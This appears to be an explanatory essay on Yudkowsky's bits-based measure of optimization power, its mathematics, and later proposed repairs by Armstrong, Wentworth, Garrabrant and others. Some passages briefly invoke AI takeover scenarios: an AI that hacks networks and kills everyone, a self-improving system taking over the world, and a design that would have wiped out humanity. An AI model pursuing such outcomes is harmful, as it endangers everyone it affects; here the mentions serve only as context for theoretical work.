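# Measuring optimization in bits, and the claim that good futures are a small target

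## What the measure was meant to do

Optimization power is a measure of how far a process pushes outcomes up a ranking from worse to better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2008 in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Roughly, it measures how unlikely a result at least as good would have been if nothing had steered events toward it, expressed in bits, the unit computer scientists use to count information. Car parts assembled by people who know how to build a car score very high, whereas the same parts thrown together at random usually score close to zero.

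Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which researched the safety of advanced AI. He began *Optimization* (2008), the first of the posts, by saying that he expected readers to ask in the coming days what he meant by "intelligence". The measure was groundwork for his answer. The picture behind it, of a tiny target in a vast space, later contributed to the claim that only a small fraction of the futures an AI might bring about would be good by human values.

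### A car and its atoms

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. The car contains about 10²⁹ atoms, which could be arranged in an unimaginable number of other ways, almost none of which is a car. He imagined picking a new arrangement at random in every Planck interval, a unit of time far shorter than any clock can measure. He thought many ages of the universe would pass before this produced a wheeled wagon, let alone an engine.

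The arrangements make up the outcome space, the set of all possible results under consideration. Even if we narrow it to the arrangements that run as vehicles, most of them serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. If we instead rearrange only the parts of the air conditioner in thousands of ways, nearly every result is a recognisable car with no working air conditioning.

"Worse" here depends on a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes without any measure of how much better one is than another. For the Corolla, the ranking is a human driver's. The target region contains every outcome ranked at least as high as the one that came about, and Yudkowsky wanted to measure its share of the whole space. A tiny fraction of possible designs would be faster, safer or cheaper to run than the Corolla, so he called it optimized but not optimal. He did not mean this as praise, and said the same of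 the Hillman Minx, an old British family car. Someone who sawed boards into random shapes and nailed them together by coin flip would not produce even a wooden wagon.

The measure requires a ranking that doesn't run in a circle. In evolutionary biology, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky did not count a system going round such a loop as optimizing, because no direction in it counts as up.

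It can also be unclear where the ranking comes from when nobody has stated one. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran the blog, commented under the first post that unless we limit the preferences a thing might have, we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky took up the problem in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string. The odds against that exact string are about a billion to one, so how do we know that no mind wanted it? He replied that a ranking is justified only if it helps us predict. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes our account of the world longer, so the description is worth including only if it shortens the account of what happens next by more than its own length. If a coin always lands heads, we can simply say so, and describing what the coin wants would not improve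 the prediction.

That rule is sensible, but it leaves room for judgment. Two observers who disagree about which goals are natural could attribute different rankings to the same system, and so calculate different numbers of bits.

A commenter called Roko questioned whether the outcome space could be described in advance. He argued that a car-maker has words for everything that matters about a finished car, whereas people who set off a leap to superhuman AI would lack the concepts to describe what matters in the world that follows, and so could not rank the outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that new knowledge mostly opens new routes to old ends. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes, for example, have the same goal as a candle-maker but reach it through physics the candle-maker never suspected. He did grant that one might have to restate one's final values in new terms, which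 is a large concession for a claim about good futures.

### Improbability in coin flips

One bit is the improbability of calling a fair coin flip correctly. Each further flip halves the probability and adds a bit. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 and the chance of twenty is 1 in 1,048,576, so a result that only one outcome in a million could match measures about 20 bits. A one-in-a-trillion result measures about 40 bits.

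Yudkowsky counts in bits because the raw fractions soon become unmanageable. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Even one exact line of 100 letters is one choice out of 26¹⁰⁰, a number with 142 digits, which is 470 in bits. Blind search is hopeless at that size. One try in every Planck interval since the Big Bang comes to some 8 × 10⁶⁰ tries, about enough to find a target of 200 bits, and a thousand further ages of the universe would add only ten bits.

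The number of bits depends on how rare an outcome is, not on how much is at stake. Yudkowsky illustrated a point about thermodynamics with a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and an observer who does not know which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right setting takes one bit of optimization, the same as making a coin land heads to win a biscuit. Capturing the difference in stakes would require a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to record how much better one is than another, and the basic measure does not use one.

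### Why "optimization process"

In these posts, an optimization process is anything, with or without a mind, that pushes outcomes up some ranking. Engineers, chess programs and natural selection are all examples. Yudkowsky was using the phrase well before he had the measure. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a benevolent AI should aim at, he warned readers that he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

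He described the change in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on 25 September 2008. In 2002 he had been thinking about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because natural selection is blind and intelligence can look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that neither thinks nor evolves but narrows what can happen. In the story, if C is bound to occur, then so are the B that leads to it and the A before that. He never finished it, but it gave him a third case to compare with natural selection and intelligence. He concluded that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

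Yudkowsky considered his measure different from the many existing definitions of intelligence as achieving goals, because "goal" is still a word about minds. People who hear it picture an agent that wants something and start debating whether a machine would grow wise enough to choose better goals, or would notice that its goals were not what the programmers had meant. Those debates make no sense when the agent is replaced with the fictional device. Yudkowsky had a personal reason to care. It took him six years to conclude that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

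Yudkowsky also chose the word "process" deliberately. One reader objected that what a person can build depends on the society around them. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, the reader said, he might manage a motor vehicle, but on a desert island probably no more than a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he avoided the word "optimizer". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, so no single crew of humans can claim all the credit.

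Yudkowsky held that the concept of a powerful optimization process was both necessary and sufficient for discussing dangerous AI. An AI whose outputs break into computer networks, build molecular machinery and kill everyone is just as dangerous if someone insists that it is mechanical and so not really intelligent. The concept therefore seems sufficient, and using it avoids many arguments over words. The claim that it is necessary rests on the idea that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future cannot do much harm or much good. This is shakier if weakness is measured in bits. In Yudkowsky's own example of a switch, a system that does nothing except flip the switch exerts one bit of optimization and settles the fate of the world. Presumably he had in mind a world where such switches are not readily available, so that harm on a global scale takes a long chain of unlikely steps.

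The measure does not imply that every mind is an efficient optimizer. When Roko protested that his own mind did not work in the way described, Yudkowsky agreed that humans are "hacks" and do not maximize any utility function. The concept is meant to help predict outcomes. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has little hope of guessing its moves or the final position, but can be fairly sure that Deep Blue will win. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will end up, by contrast, one normally has to work out every collision. The more powerful Yudkowsky thinks a mind is, the more probability he assigns to outcomes that mind ranks highly.

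### The posts and the quarrel behind them

Yudkowsky published "Optimization" on 13 September 2008 to summarize ideas he planned to use later. He returned to them in October, in four posts on successive days. "Aiming at the Target" (26 October) covered predicting a mind by its preferences, and "Measuring Optimization Power" (27 October) covered the measure itself. "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization" (28 October) used the measure to define intelligence as optimization that is efficient with resources and works in many different fields. He replied to Hanson in "Economic Definition of Intelligence?" on 29 October.

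Yudkowsky was then posting on Hanson's blog almost daily, and the two disagreed about the future of AI, chiefly about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a possibility nicknamed "foom". Their debate proper started on 12 November, two weeks after the last of these posts, when Hanson asked what it would take to believe in an imaginary company that improves its own tools until it can take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky considered the definition of intelligence an important part of the same dispute.

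Hanson's first objection to the measure was that wealth and power also let people bring about things that were unlikely beforehand, and he asked what sets intelligence apart. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary field, and that he would deal with the rest in the next day's post. Hanson was still dissatisfied after that post. He wanted what economists call a production function, which relates a system's output on a given task to its inputs and features.

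Yudkowsky's reply of 29 October best explains why he measured optimization by rarity. He wanted a definition that was not specific to humans, and compared using an IQ test to the Wright brothers using a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. He also wanted to compare minds that care about different things. The average utility each mind achieves can't do this, because adding 3 to every number in a utility function, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves it the same utility function, so one mind's score of 80 can't be compared with another's 40. The rarity of equally good outcomes does not change under such rescaling. He thought market prices were no better, because someone has to set them, and a society whose hedge funds have poor judgment gets poor valuations.

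Yudkowsky did not claim to have invented the underlying idea. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, and Yudkowsky picked out one by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum as the nearest to his own. They defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers, beforehand, like an immense search space. This definition already had most of the parts of Yudkowsky's measure, to which he added a measurement in bits. "Adequate" marks off a target region, the search space is the space of outcomes, and "quickly" corresponds to using resources economically.

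Nobody can count the possible outcomes for most problems outside small, formal settings, as Yudkowsky said more than once. He compared the measure to exact Bayesian updating, the ideal rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, which people also approximate and rarely carry out in full. Such an ideal can still help people think more carefully, provided it is clear what it is an ideal of. That requires knowing what goes into the number, and how much of it depends on the process being measured and how much on the way an observer defines the space of outcomes. A the second question is what the measure can show about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in the first post that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good, but a method of measuring targets cannot by itself establish how small the good region is, or how hard it would be for an AI to reach.

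## How the bits are computed

Computing Yudkowsky's measure requires an outcome, a ranking of outcomes, and a base distribution, meaning the probability each outcome would have if no optimization took place. We add up the base probabilities of every outcome in the target region, which gives the chance of doing at least this well without any steering. The bits of optimization are the base-2 logarithm of one over that chance. For an outcome x,

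OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ≥ x)

where OP is optimization power, P is the base distribution, and "y ≥ x" takes in every outcome y that ranks level with x or above it. If all outcomes are equally likely, P(y ≥ x) is just the size of the target region divided by the size of the outcome space. Where the base distribution comes from is a harder question, but the arithmetic is the same for any choice.

### Eight outcomes and ten coins

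Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an example in 2012. Eight outcomes, X0 to X7, are equally likely, and a system assigns them utilities from 0 to 7. If the system brings about X7, no other outcome is as good, so the target region is 1/8 of the space and the score is 3 bits. If it brings about X6, two outcomes are at least as good, so the region is 1/4 of the space and the score is 2 bits. For X4, the region contains four outcomes, or 1/2 of the space, and the score is 1 bit. X0 scores 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good.

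Moving from X6 to X7 gains a whole bit, whereas moving from X0 to X1 gains only 0.19. These gains depend only on the order of the utilities, so any other eight numbers in the same order would give the same bits.

Ten flips of a fair coin, with heads preferred, show why the formula counts every outcome "at least as good" and not just the exact result. Each sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so counting only the exact result would give every sequence 10 bits. Under the formula, a sequence with eight heads scores 4.2 bits, because 56 of the 1,024 sequences contain eight or more heads. Nine heads score 6.5 bits, ten heads score 10, and five heads, the expected number, score 0.7.

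A process can score some bits by luck alone, as in the five heads example. A random draw from Armstrong's eight outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, and only a process that always landed on X0 would average zero. This is harmless when scores run to hundreds of bits, but it causes problems below, where the scores are small.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also wanted the number to serve as evidence. He wrote that it "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized events strongly suggest an optimization process. A commenter compared this to a well-known mistake with p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimizer compared with without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits.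 A 10-bit result is then evidence that there isn't one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's inference would work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits, but the formula doesn't include that assumption.

### Adding bits, and the machine that solves a puzzle twice

Bits of optimization add up across independent systems, as Shannon's bits of information do. In Armstrong's illustration, a process hits a target filling 1/4 of one outcome space (2 bits) and a target filling 1/8 of another (3 bits). The chance of hitting both targets without steering is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. We can therefore measure how much someone optimized their kitchen without describing unrelated systems elsewhere.

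Adding the two systems' scores gives the exact joint score only if "at least as good" means at least as good in both systems. If the ranking lets a gain in one system offset a loss in the other, the target region is larger and the joint score is lower. For example, two copies of Armstrong's eight outcomes give 64 possible pairs, which can be ranked by total utility. A process that achieves X6 in one copy and X7 in the other has a total of 13. Three pairs have a total of at least 13, namely X6 with X7, X7 with X6, and X7 with X7. The joint score is therefore about 4.4 bits, while the separate scores add up to 5. For any ranking that prefers improvements in each system, the joint score is at most the sum of the separate scores.

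Additivity also creates a puzzle, which another commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked through. Suppose a toy Rubik's cube has eight equally likely positions, of which six are equally bad, a seventh is better, and the eighth is solved. A machine that always leaves the cube solved scores 3 bits. If it is given a scrambled cube again, it scores another 3, for a total of 6 bits over the 64 possible pairs of positions. This total is correct, but the machine has not become stronger by repeating the task.

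Dividing by the number of cubes brings the score back to 3. This works for a machine that always does the same thing, but not for an erratic one. Suppose a machine sometimes stops at the next-best position, worth 2 bits, and we see it do so twice in three attempts. Its average is 7/3, or about 2.3 bits. But if it solves the cube 9,999 times in 10,000 and those three attempts were unrepresentative, its real average is almost exactly 3. The commenter proposed using the expected value instead, which averages the bits for every possible result, weighted by how often the machine would produce it. He kept "optimization pressure exerted" for what a process did on a given occasion and used "optimization power" for the expected value.

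I think the distinction is needed for people as well as machines, and the commenter's example was a human life. Someone might exert a trillion bits on the universe in the life they lead, but average only a million across reruns of that life with small accidental changes. We would then use the expected value to describe the person, because the trillion bits describe what happened in a single run.

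Another way to measure power is to divide the total number of bits by time. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether an agent's power should be a rate in bits per second. He then objected that such a rate is proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

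### The switch and the photon

Yudkowsky described his formula as an entropy calculation. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many detailed states a system might be in, given what we know about it. A small target region contains few states, so it has low entropy. He suggested calling the bits the "negentropy" of a system relative to a preference ordering. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system cannot fall, but things can still get better by somebody's ranking. He explained why using the example of a switch that saves or destroys the world.

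The operator forces the switch to 1, whichever way it was set. Two different pasts now lead to the same setting. The basic laws of physics do not merge two pasts into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, for example in a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. One bit of entropy has then moved from the switch to the photon. The operator cares a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so by the operator's ranking the world has improved and nothing has been lost.

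A model with two variables shows why that indifference matters. The switch starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The photon can also be 0 or 1, but we know it starts at 0. A reversible process can send the two possible starting states to any two different states, but not to the same one. It can therefore set the switch to 1 in both cases, as long as the photon ends at 0 in one case and 1 in the other. An operator who wants the switch at 1 and doesn't care about the photon goes from an even chance of success to certainty.

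Suppose the operator also wants, just as strongly, for the photon to stay at 0. At the start, the photon wish is certain to come true and the switch wish has an even chance, so 1.5 wishes come true on average. After the process runs, the switch wish is certain and the photon wish has an even chance, so the average is still 1.5. No reversible process can do better, because only one combined state grants both wishes and the two starting states must end in different states.

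Yudkowsky claimed that, in general, optimization would be impossible for someone who cared about every variable in this way. He called such preferences "maxentropy preferences", meaning that they are as disordered as they can be. He compared them to the reverse case, a mind trying to learn about a universe with no regularities. We can improve our surroundings because we care about only a few things and can dump disorder into the vast remainder, which includes the heat from our own brains.

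One commenter asked whether a different mind, looking at the same event, might see a photon-maker that had bumped into a switch by accident. Physics doesn't rule that out. The number of bits depends on both the event and how outcomes are ranked, and a ranking that favors producing photons is as well defined as the operator's.

Armstrong found a limit to the comparison with entropy by considering a coin flip between X7 and X4. The standard rule for combining the entropies of separate possibilities is to average them and add the entropy of not knowing which one is the case. Applied to the bits, this gives an average of 2 plus 1 for the coin flip, or 3. But getting X7 with certainty also scores 3 bits, and a half chance of something worse can't be as good as that. The rule assumes that possibilities don't overlap, while X7's target region lies inside X4's, so the bits of an uncertain result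 need a different rule.

### What a ranking leaves out

The natural rule is to average the bits of the possible outcomes, adding nothing for uncertainty, so the coin flip between X4 and X7 scores 2 bits, the same as X6 for certain. Armstrong showed that this rule cannot be right in general. If the utility of X7 is ten trillion instead of 7, the coin flip is worth about five trillion, while the certain X6 is still worth 6. If the utility of X6 is then raised to one less than ten trillion, the certain X6 is worth about twice as much as the coin flip. The order of the eight outcomes and their bits are the same in both cases, so the bits cannot determine which option is better.

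Armstrong also tried treating every gamble as an outcome, with all possible mixtures of the eight outcomes equally likely. The certainty of X7 is then a single point in a continuum, so its probability is zero and its score is infinite. If we still average scores, a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of X7, and otherwise the worst outcome, scores higher than X6 for certain, although almost every other option would be better than that gamble. He concluded that anyone using the measure has to fix the list of possible outcomes at the start and keep to it.

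A more ordinary case, involving money, came up in the comments on another post by Armstrong, *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Someone who wants as much money as possible and someone who wants the highest possible logarithm of money rank all definite sums identically, so the formula assigns both the same bits. But they can choose differently when the outcome is uncertain. If both are offered either $1,000 or a coin flip between $10 and $10,000, the first person takes the coin flip because it is worth $5,005 on average. The second takes the $1,000 because it scores 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the coin flip averages 2.5.

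Armstrong's broader complaint in that post was that the bits measure how rare a solution is, not how good it is. He argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its plan takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human plan but is only slightly better. A commenter gave an example in which every solution is worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit then secures at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. Another reader thought this counted in favour of the measure, because in such a case the world leaves little room for improvement and the optimizer is not at fault. That seems a fair defence of the bits as a measure of steering, but they still don't show how much the steering mattered.

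In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that judging a mind by uncertain results requires its utility function, and he proposed counting plans instead of outcomes. The observer works out the expected utility of every plan the mind might have adopted, then finds the share with an expected utility at least as high as that of the chosen plan. If that share is 4 in 1,000, the choice scores about 8 bits. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 leaves the plans in the same order, so the score does not change. But the expected utilities depend on the observer's probabilities. If the mind knows more than the observer, some of its best plans will look mediocre and the observer will underestimate it. Yudkowsky said the main sign of this would be that the mind regularly did better than the observer had expected.

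Counting plans did not catch on as a definition. Two years after Armstrong's posts, *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) still asked for one. It described *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, as defining optimization power only through equally vague terms. One reply suggested using regret, the gap between the best payoff theoretically available and the payoff achieved. Regret handles gambles, but it is in units of utility, so it changes when we rescale the utilities. Armstrong replied that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

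### Six conditions

In *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) make the most systematic attempt at a repair, hoping for a theory of optimization comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of information. Their appendix contains a small counterexample to the averaged bits, in which three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst or the best.

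The middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, against 2 for the coin flip, so anyone with these utilities should choose it. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so it scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The coin flip scores zero half the time and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the other half, so it averages 0.79 bits, more than the middle outcome even though it is the worse choice.

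Doing nothing leaves each outcome with its default probability of one third, which gives an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. The sure middle outcome has a higher expected utility than doing nothing but a lower score, while the coin flip has a lower expected utility but a higher score. Subtracting 0.72 from every score would correctly give doing nothing a score of zero, but the sure middle outcome would then have a negative score and the coin flip a positive one.

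This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities, which nothing in the ranking justifies. The middle outcome lies three quarters of the way from worst to best on the utility scale. In bits it lies only 37% of the way, because moving from the worst outcome to the middle one shrinks the target region by a third, while moving from the middle one to the best halves it.

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a proper measure should satisfy. It compares the default probabilities with the probabilities that result from an action, using a utility function. They wanted six things:

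1. Small changes in the probabilities or the utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. So does adding the same number to every utility.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. A coin flip between two actions scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

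They asked for the scaling conditions because a utility function has no natural unit or zero, which was also Yudkowsky's reason for measuring rarity. Utility functions rest on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone who chooses consistently among gambles acts as if maximizing expected utility. Those choices fix only the ratios between differences in utility. The averaging condition keeps the analogy with Shannon's entropy, which is the average information of the individual results.

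Yudkowsky's averaged bits satisfy the two scaling conditions and the averaging condition, but fail the other three. Continuity fails, for example, when the utilities are 0, 3 and 4 and the middle one rises gradually toward 4. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the top two utilities tie, when its score drops to 0.58.

The pair proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility in a different unit. The proof is short. By the averaging condition, an action's score is the average of scores attached to individual outcomes. By the condition on better actions, those outcome scores order all gambles exactly as the utilities do, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then makes them a rescaled copy of the utilities. The zero condition fixes the zero point at the default. What remains is

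OP = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) ÷ (a unit)

and the only freedom is in the choice of unit. It could be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, for instance.

They had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and certainly not just repeat expected utility. They called the theorem moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions. The evidence is not conclusive because the unit may depend on the default probabilities and the utilities in complicated ways. For example, the unit could be the standard deviation of utility under the default, as long as the possible outcomes differ in utility. Getting the middle outcome for certain would then be 0.39 standard deviations better than doing nothing. Teachers and psychologists find scores of this kind useful, but the scores don't measure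 how small a target someone hit, which is what the bits were meant to measure.

### Measures that use the utilities

The pair's earlier post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reviewed several alternatives, including their own attempt to put utilities into Yudkowsky's formula. This version measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst one, then computes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the running example, the top outcome contributes 4 of the total of 7, which gives 0.81 bits. The coin flip scores 0.40 bits and the sure middle outcome scores zero, so this version still ranks the coin flip higher.

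They also rejected this version because adding an imaginary outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of happening changes the scores, which are measured from the worst outcome. They wrote that this could make the score arbitrarily low, but by the formula in their August post, it pushes the scores back toward Yudkowsky's original ones. For example, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the top outcome's score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. The objection still holds, because an event that cannot happen should not affect the score.

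John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had approached the problem through coding theory in 2021. He turned the utilities into a probability distribution that makes better outcomes more probable. If each extra unit of utility doubles the probability, the utilities 0, 3 and 4 become weights of 1, 8 and 16, which total 25. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so the worst takes 4.64 bits, the middle 1.64 and the best 0.64. The sure middle outcome therefore takes 1.64 bits to describe, and the coin flip between the other two takes 2.64 on average. This 1-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility. The same holds for any two actions, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average description length.

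The equivalence is elegant but doesn't yield a natural unit. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 changes the saving to 2 bits, even though the preferences are the same. The two authors concluded that a bit of this kind is just a unit of utility.

In 2012, Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimization and agents, tentatively proposed dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its current size. He wanted the sign of the score to show whether expected utility was rising or falling, and constant power to mean exponential growth. In the running example, this becomes the gain over the default divided by 2.33, and the sure middle outcome scores 0.29. Adding 3 to all the utilities reduces that to 0.125, so the proposal fails the condition on adding a constant.

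Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested dropping the averaging condition. He defines an action's disturbance as how far it moves the probabilities from their default, for better or worse. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally high expected utility. Someone who changes the world drastically to get a modest benefit therefore earns credit only for the benefit.

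To measure disturbance, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a default p and an alternative q, it is the sum over outcomes of p × log₂(p/q). In the running example, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 changes the probabilities from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This divergence, 0.14 bits, is the score of the sure middle outcome. The score is negative for an action that makes things worse, such as the coin flip (−0.02 bits), and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default's expected utility.

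| Score | Do nothing | Sure middle outcome | Coin flip, worst or best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| The same, weighted by utility | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Wentworth, bits saved | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Altair, relative gain | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Garrabrant, least disturbance | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the five remaining conditions. However, it scores an action's whole distribution of outcomes and does not assign bits to a single outcome that has already happened. Also, if an action makes the best outcome certain, the others have zero probability and the divergence is infinite, whether there were three outcomes or three billion. Reversing the two distributions in the divergence would fix this. With three outcomes, making the best one certain would then score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, as in Yudkowsky's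 formula. The authors said that other ways of measuring disturbance were possible.

### Whether optimization needs a utility function

Altair later came to think that the search for a utility-based measure was a mistake. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he sharply distinguished optimization from agents. He used "optimization" to mean only a system's state moving up an ordering, and "agent" to mean something that models the effects of its actions, knows that those effects are uncertain, and so needs a utility function to choose.

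His example has five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top, with the system now in C. An agent might have to choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. To choose in a principled way, it must decide how much better E is than D. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeated small adjustments, involves no such choice because it only finds which direction is downhill and takes a step. Natural selection doesn't involve one either, since mutations occur and some of the organisms that carry them die.

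If Altair is right, most of the failures above don't count against Yudkowsky's measure. The counterexample with 0, 3 and 4 compares two gambles, and a measure of optimization doesn't have to rank gambles. One commenter in the thread conceded that, from this perspective, the original definition's supposed deficiency might not be so serious.

Others disagreed. One commenter pointed out that an agent could choose between the two gambles without a utility function, for example at random, so facing a gamble does not by itself require one. Another imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. Those frequencies look like weights on the outcomes, although nobody would call the ball an agent. Altair answered that he had never needed weights to understand optimization, and that he had worked only with deterministic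 systems, where events can unfold in only one way and the question of how often something happens does not arise.

I find his distinction persuasive for results that already exist. Once the Corolla has been built, a ranking and a base distribution are enough to count its bits. The problem returns when we rate a process in advance or over many attempts, as with the erratic cube-solver, because we then need an average. Averaging the bits gives outcomes numerical values that the ranking didn't contain. This does little harm for the cube-solver, because we only want its typical score. It matters much more for someone choosing between a safe AI design with middling prospects and a risky one that might turn out very well or very badly.

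mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had doubts of their own about the project. They wondered whether utility functions might already be the right measure of optimization, in which case there would be nothing further to find. They also suspected that they had copied the form of Shannon's theory without its substance, and that a clear practical use might have been a better guide. They did not plan to continue, but suggested that someone else should look at sequences of events. Shannon had required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each, and they had no equivalent yet for optimization that proceeds in steps. A simple version would require the score for moving from one set of probabilities to a third to equal the scores of the two steps in between. Any such rule has to say which probabilities each step counts from, so it depends on the choice of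 base distribution from the start.

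## Improbable compared with what?

Armstrong imagined an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or higher, and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, the agent could have printed any of 10¹⁰ numbers, and only 0 is that good, so it scores about 33 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the same choice scores about 66 bits. The agent hasn't done anything harder or cleverer the second time. Its score doubles because the larger printer can print many more numbers that are worse than 0.

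Armstrong credited the point to Tim Tyler, a commenter whose own example was finding the smallest prime above a million. The problem is the same whether we search the numbers below a billion or below a trillion, but the higher limit adds about ten bits.

Counting fails when there is no limit on the numbers. As the printer's limit rises, the share of numbers as good as 0 shrinks toward zero, so the score for 0 grows without bound. Another commenter noted that if we prefer larger numbers, infinitely many are better than any number we name, so a million and a trillion both score zero.

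The figure of 33 bits assumes that, without the agent, every number up to the limit would have been equally likely. Suppose instead that the printer, left alone, picks a length between one and ten digits at random, and then a random number of that length. It prints 0 once in 100 times, so the agent scores 6.6 bits. If the printer can pick up to twenty digits, it prints 0 once in 200 times and the agent scores 7.6. Yudkowsky's definition permits any of these assumptions. *Measuring Optimization Power* refers to "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities" but doesn't specify one, and the agent's score can't be calculated until someone does.

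### Counting every outcome equally

The simplest base distribution gives every outcome the same probability, which is how Yudkowsky treated the atoms of the Corolla. It requires no knowledge of how the world works, which is also its flaw. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes in which the first is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the rest are a huge number of different ways for them to fail. If the list has a million entries, anyone who wants the laws to hold scores about 20 bits for something that was going to happen anyway.

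Equal counting also depends on how we describe the outcomes. In an example from the discussion of Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), the outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, with larger numbers preferred and equal stretches of the line equally likely. The chance of getting at least 0.75 is 1/4, so 0.75 scores 2 bits. Now suppose the number is the side of a square tile in metres, and a second observer describes the same tiles by area. A tile with a side of 0.75 metres has an area of 0.5625 square metres. If equal ranges of area are equally likely, the chance of a tile at least that large is 0.4375, and the score is 1.2 bits, even though both observers rank the tiles in the same order.

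We can't determine from the ranking whether to use sides or areas. If we knew that a machine cut the tiles by choosing a side length at random, we would use sides, but then we would no longer be counting outcomes equally out of ignorance. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls an arbitrary step elsewhere in the theory an "unjustified hack" and compares it to using equal probabilities when we have no idea what the probabilities are.

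### Doing nothing, or acting at random

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the base distribution to be what we expect to happen if the agent doesn't act, or takes some default action. A reply under their first post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, we think the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. The robot tidies it and so scores 11 bits.

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids giving the agent credit for the laws of physics. But it requires predicting a situation that didn't occur, and deciding what "doing nothing" means. If a pilot flying by hand lets go of the controls, the plane may crash, so an ordinary landing scores well. If doing nothing means leaving the autopilot on, the same landing might score almost nothing. The default also depends on the surroundings. One commenter noted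 that getting a taco is far less likely by default in a desert than in Berkeley, California, and asked how we know this. The commenter called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem".

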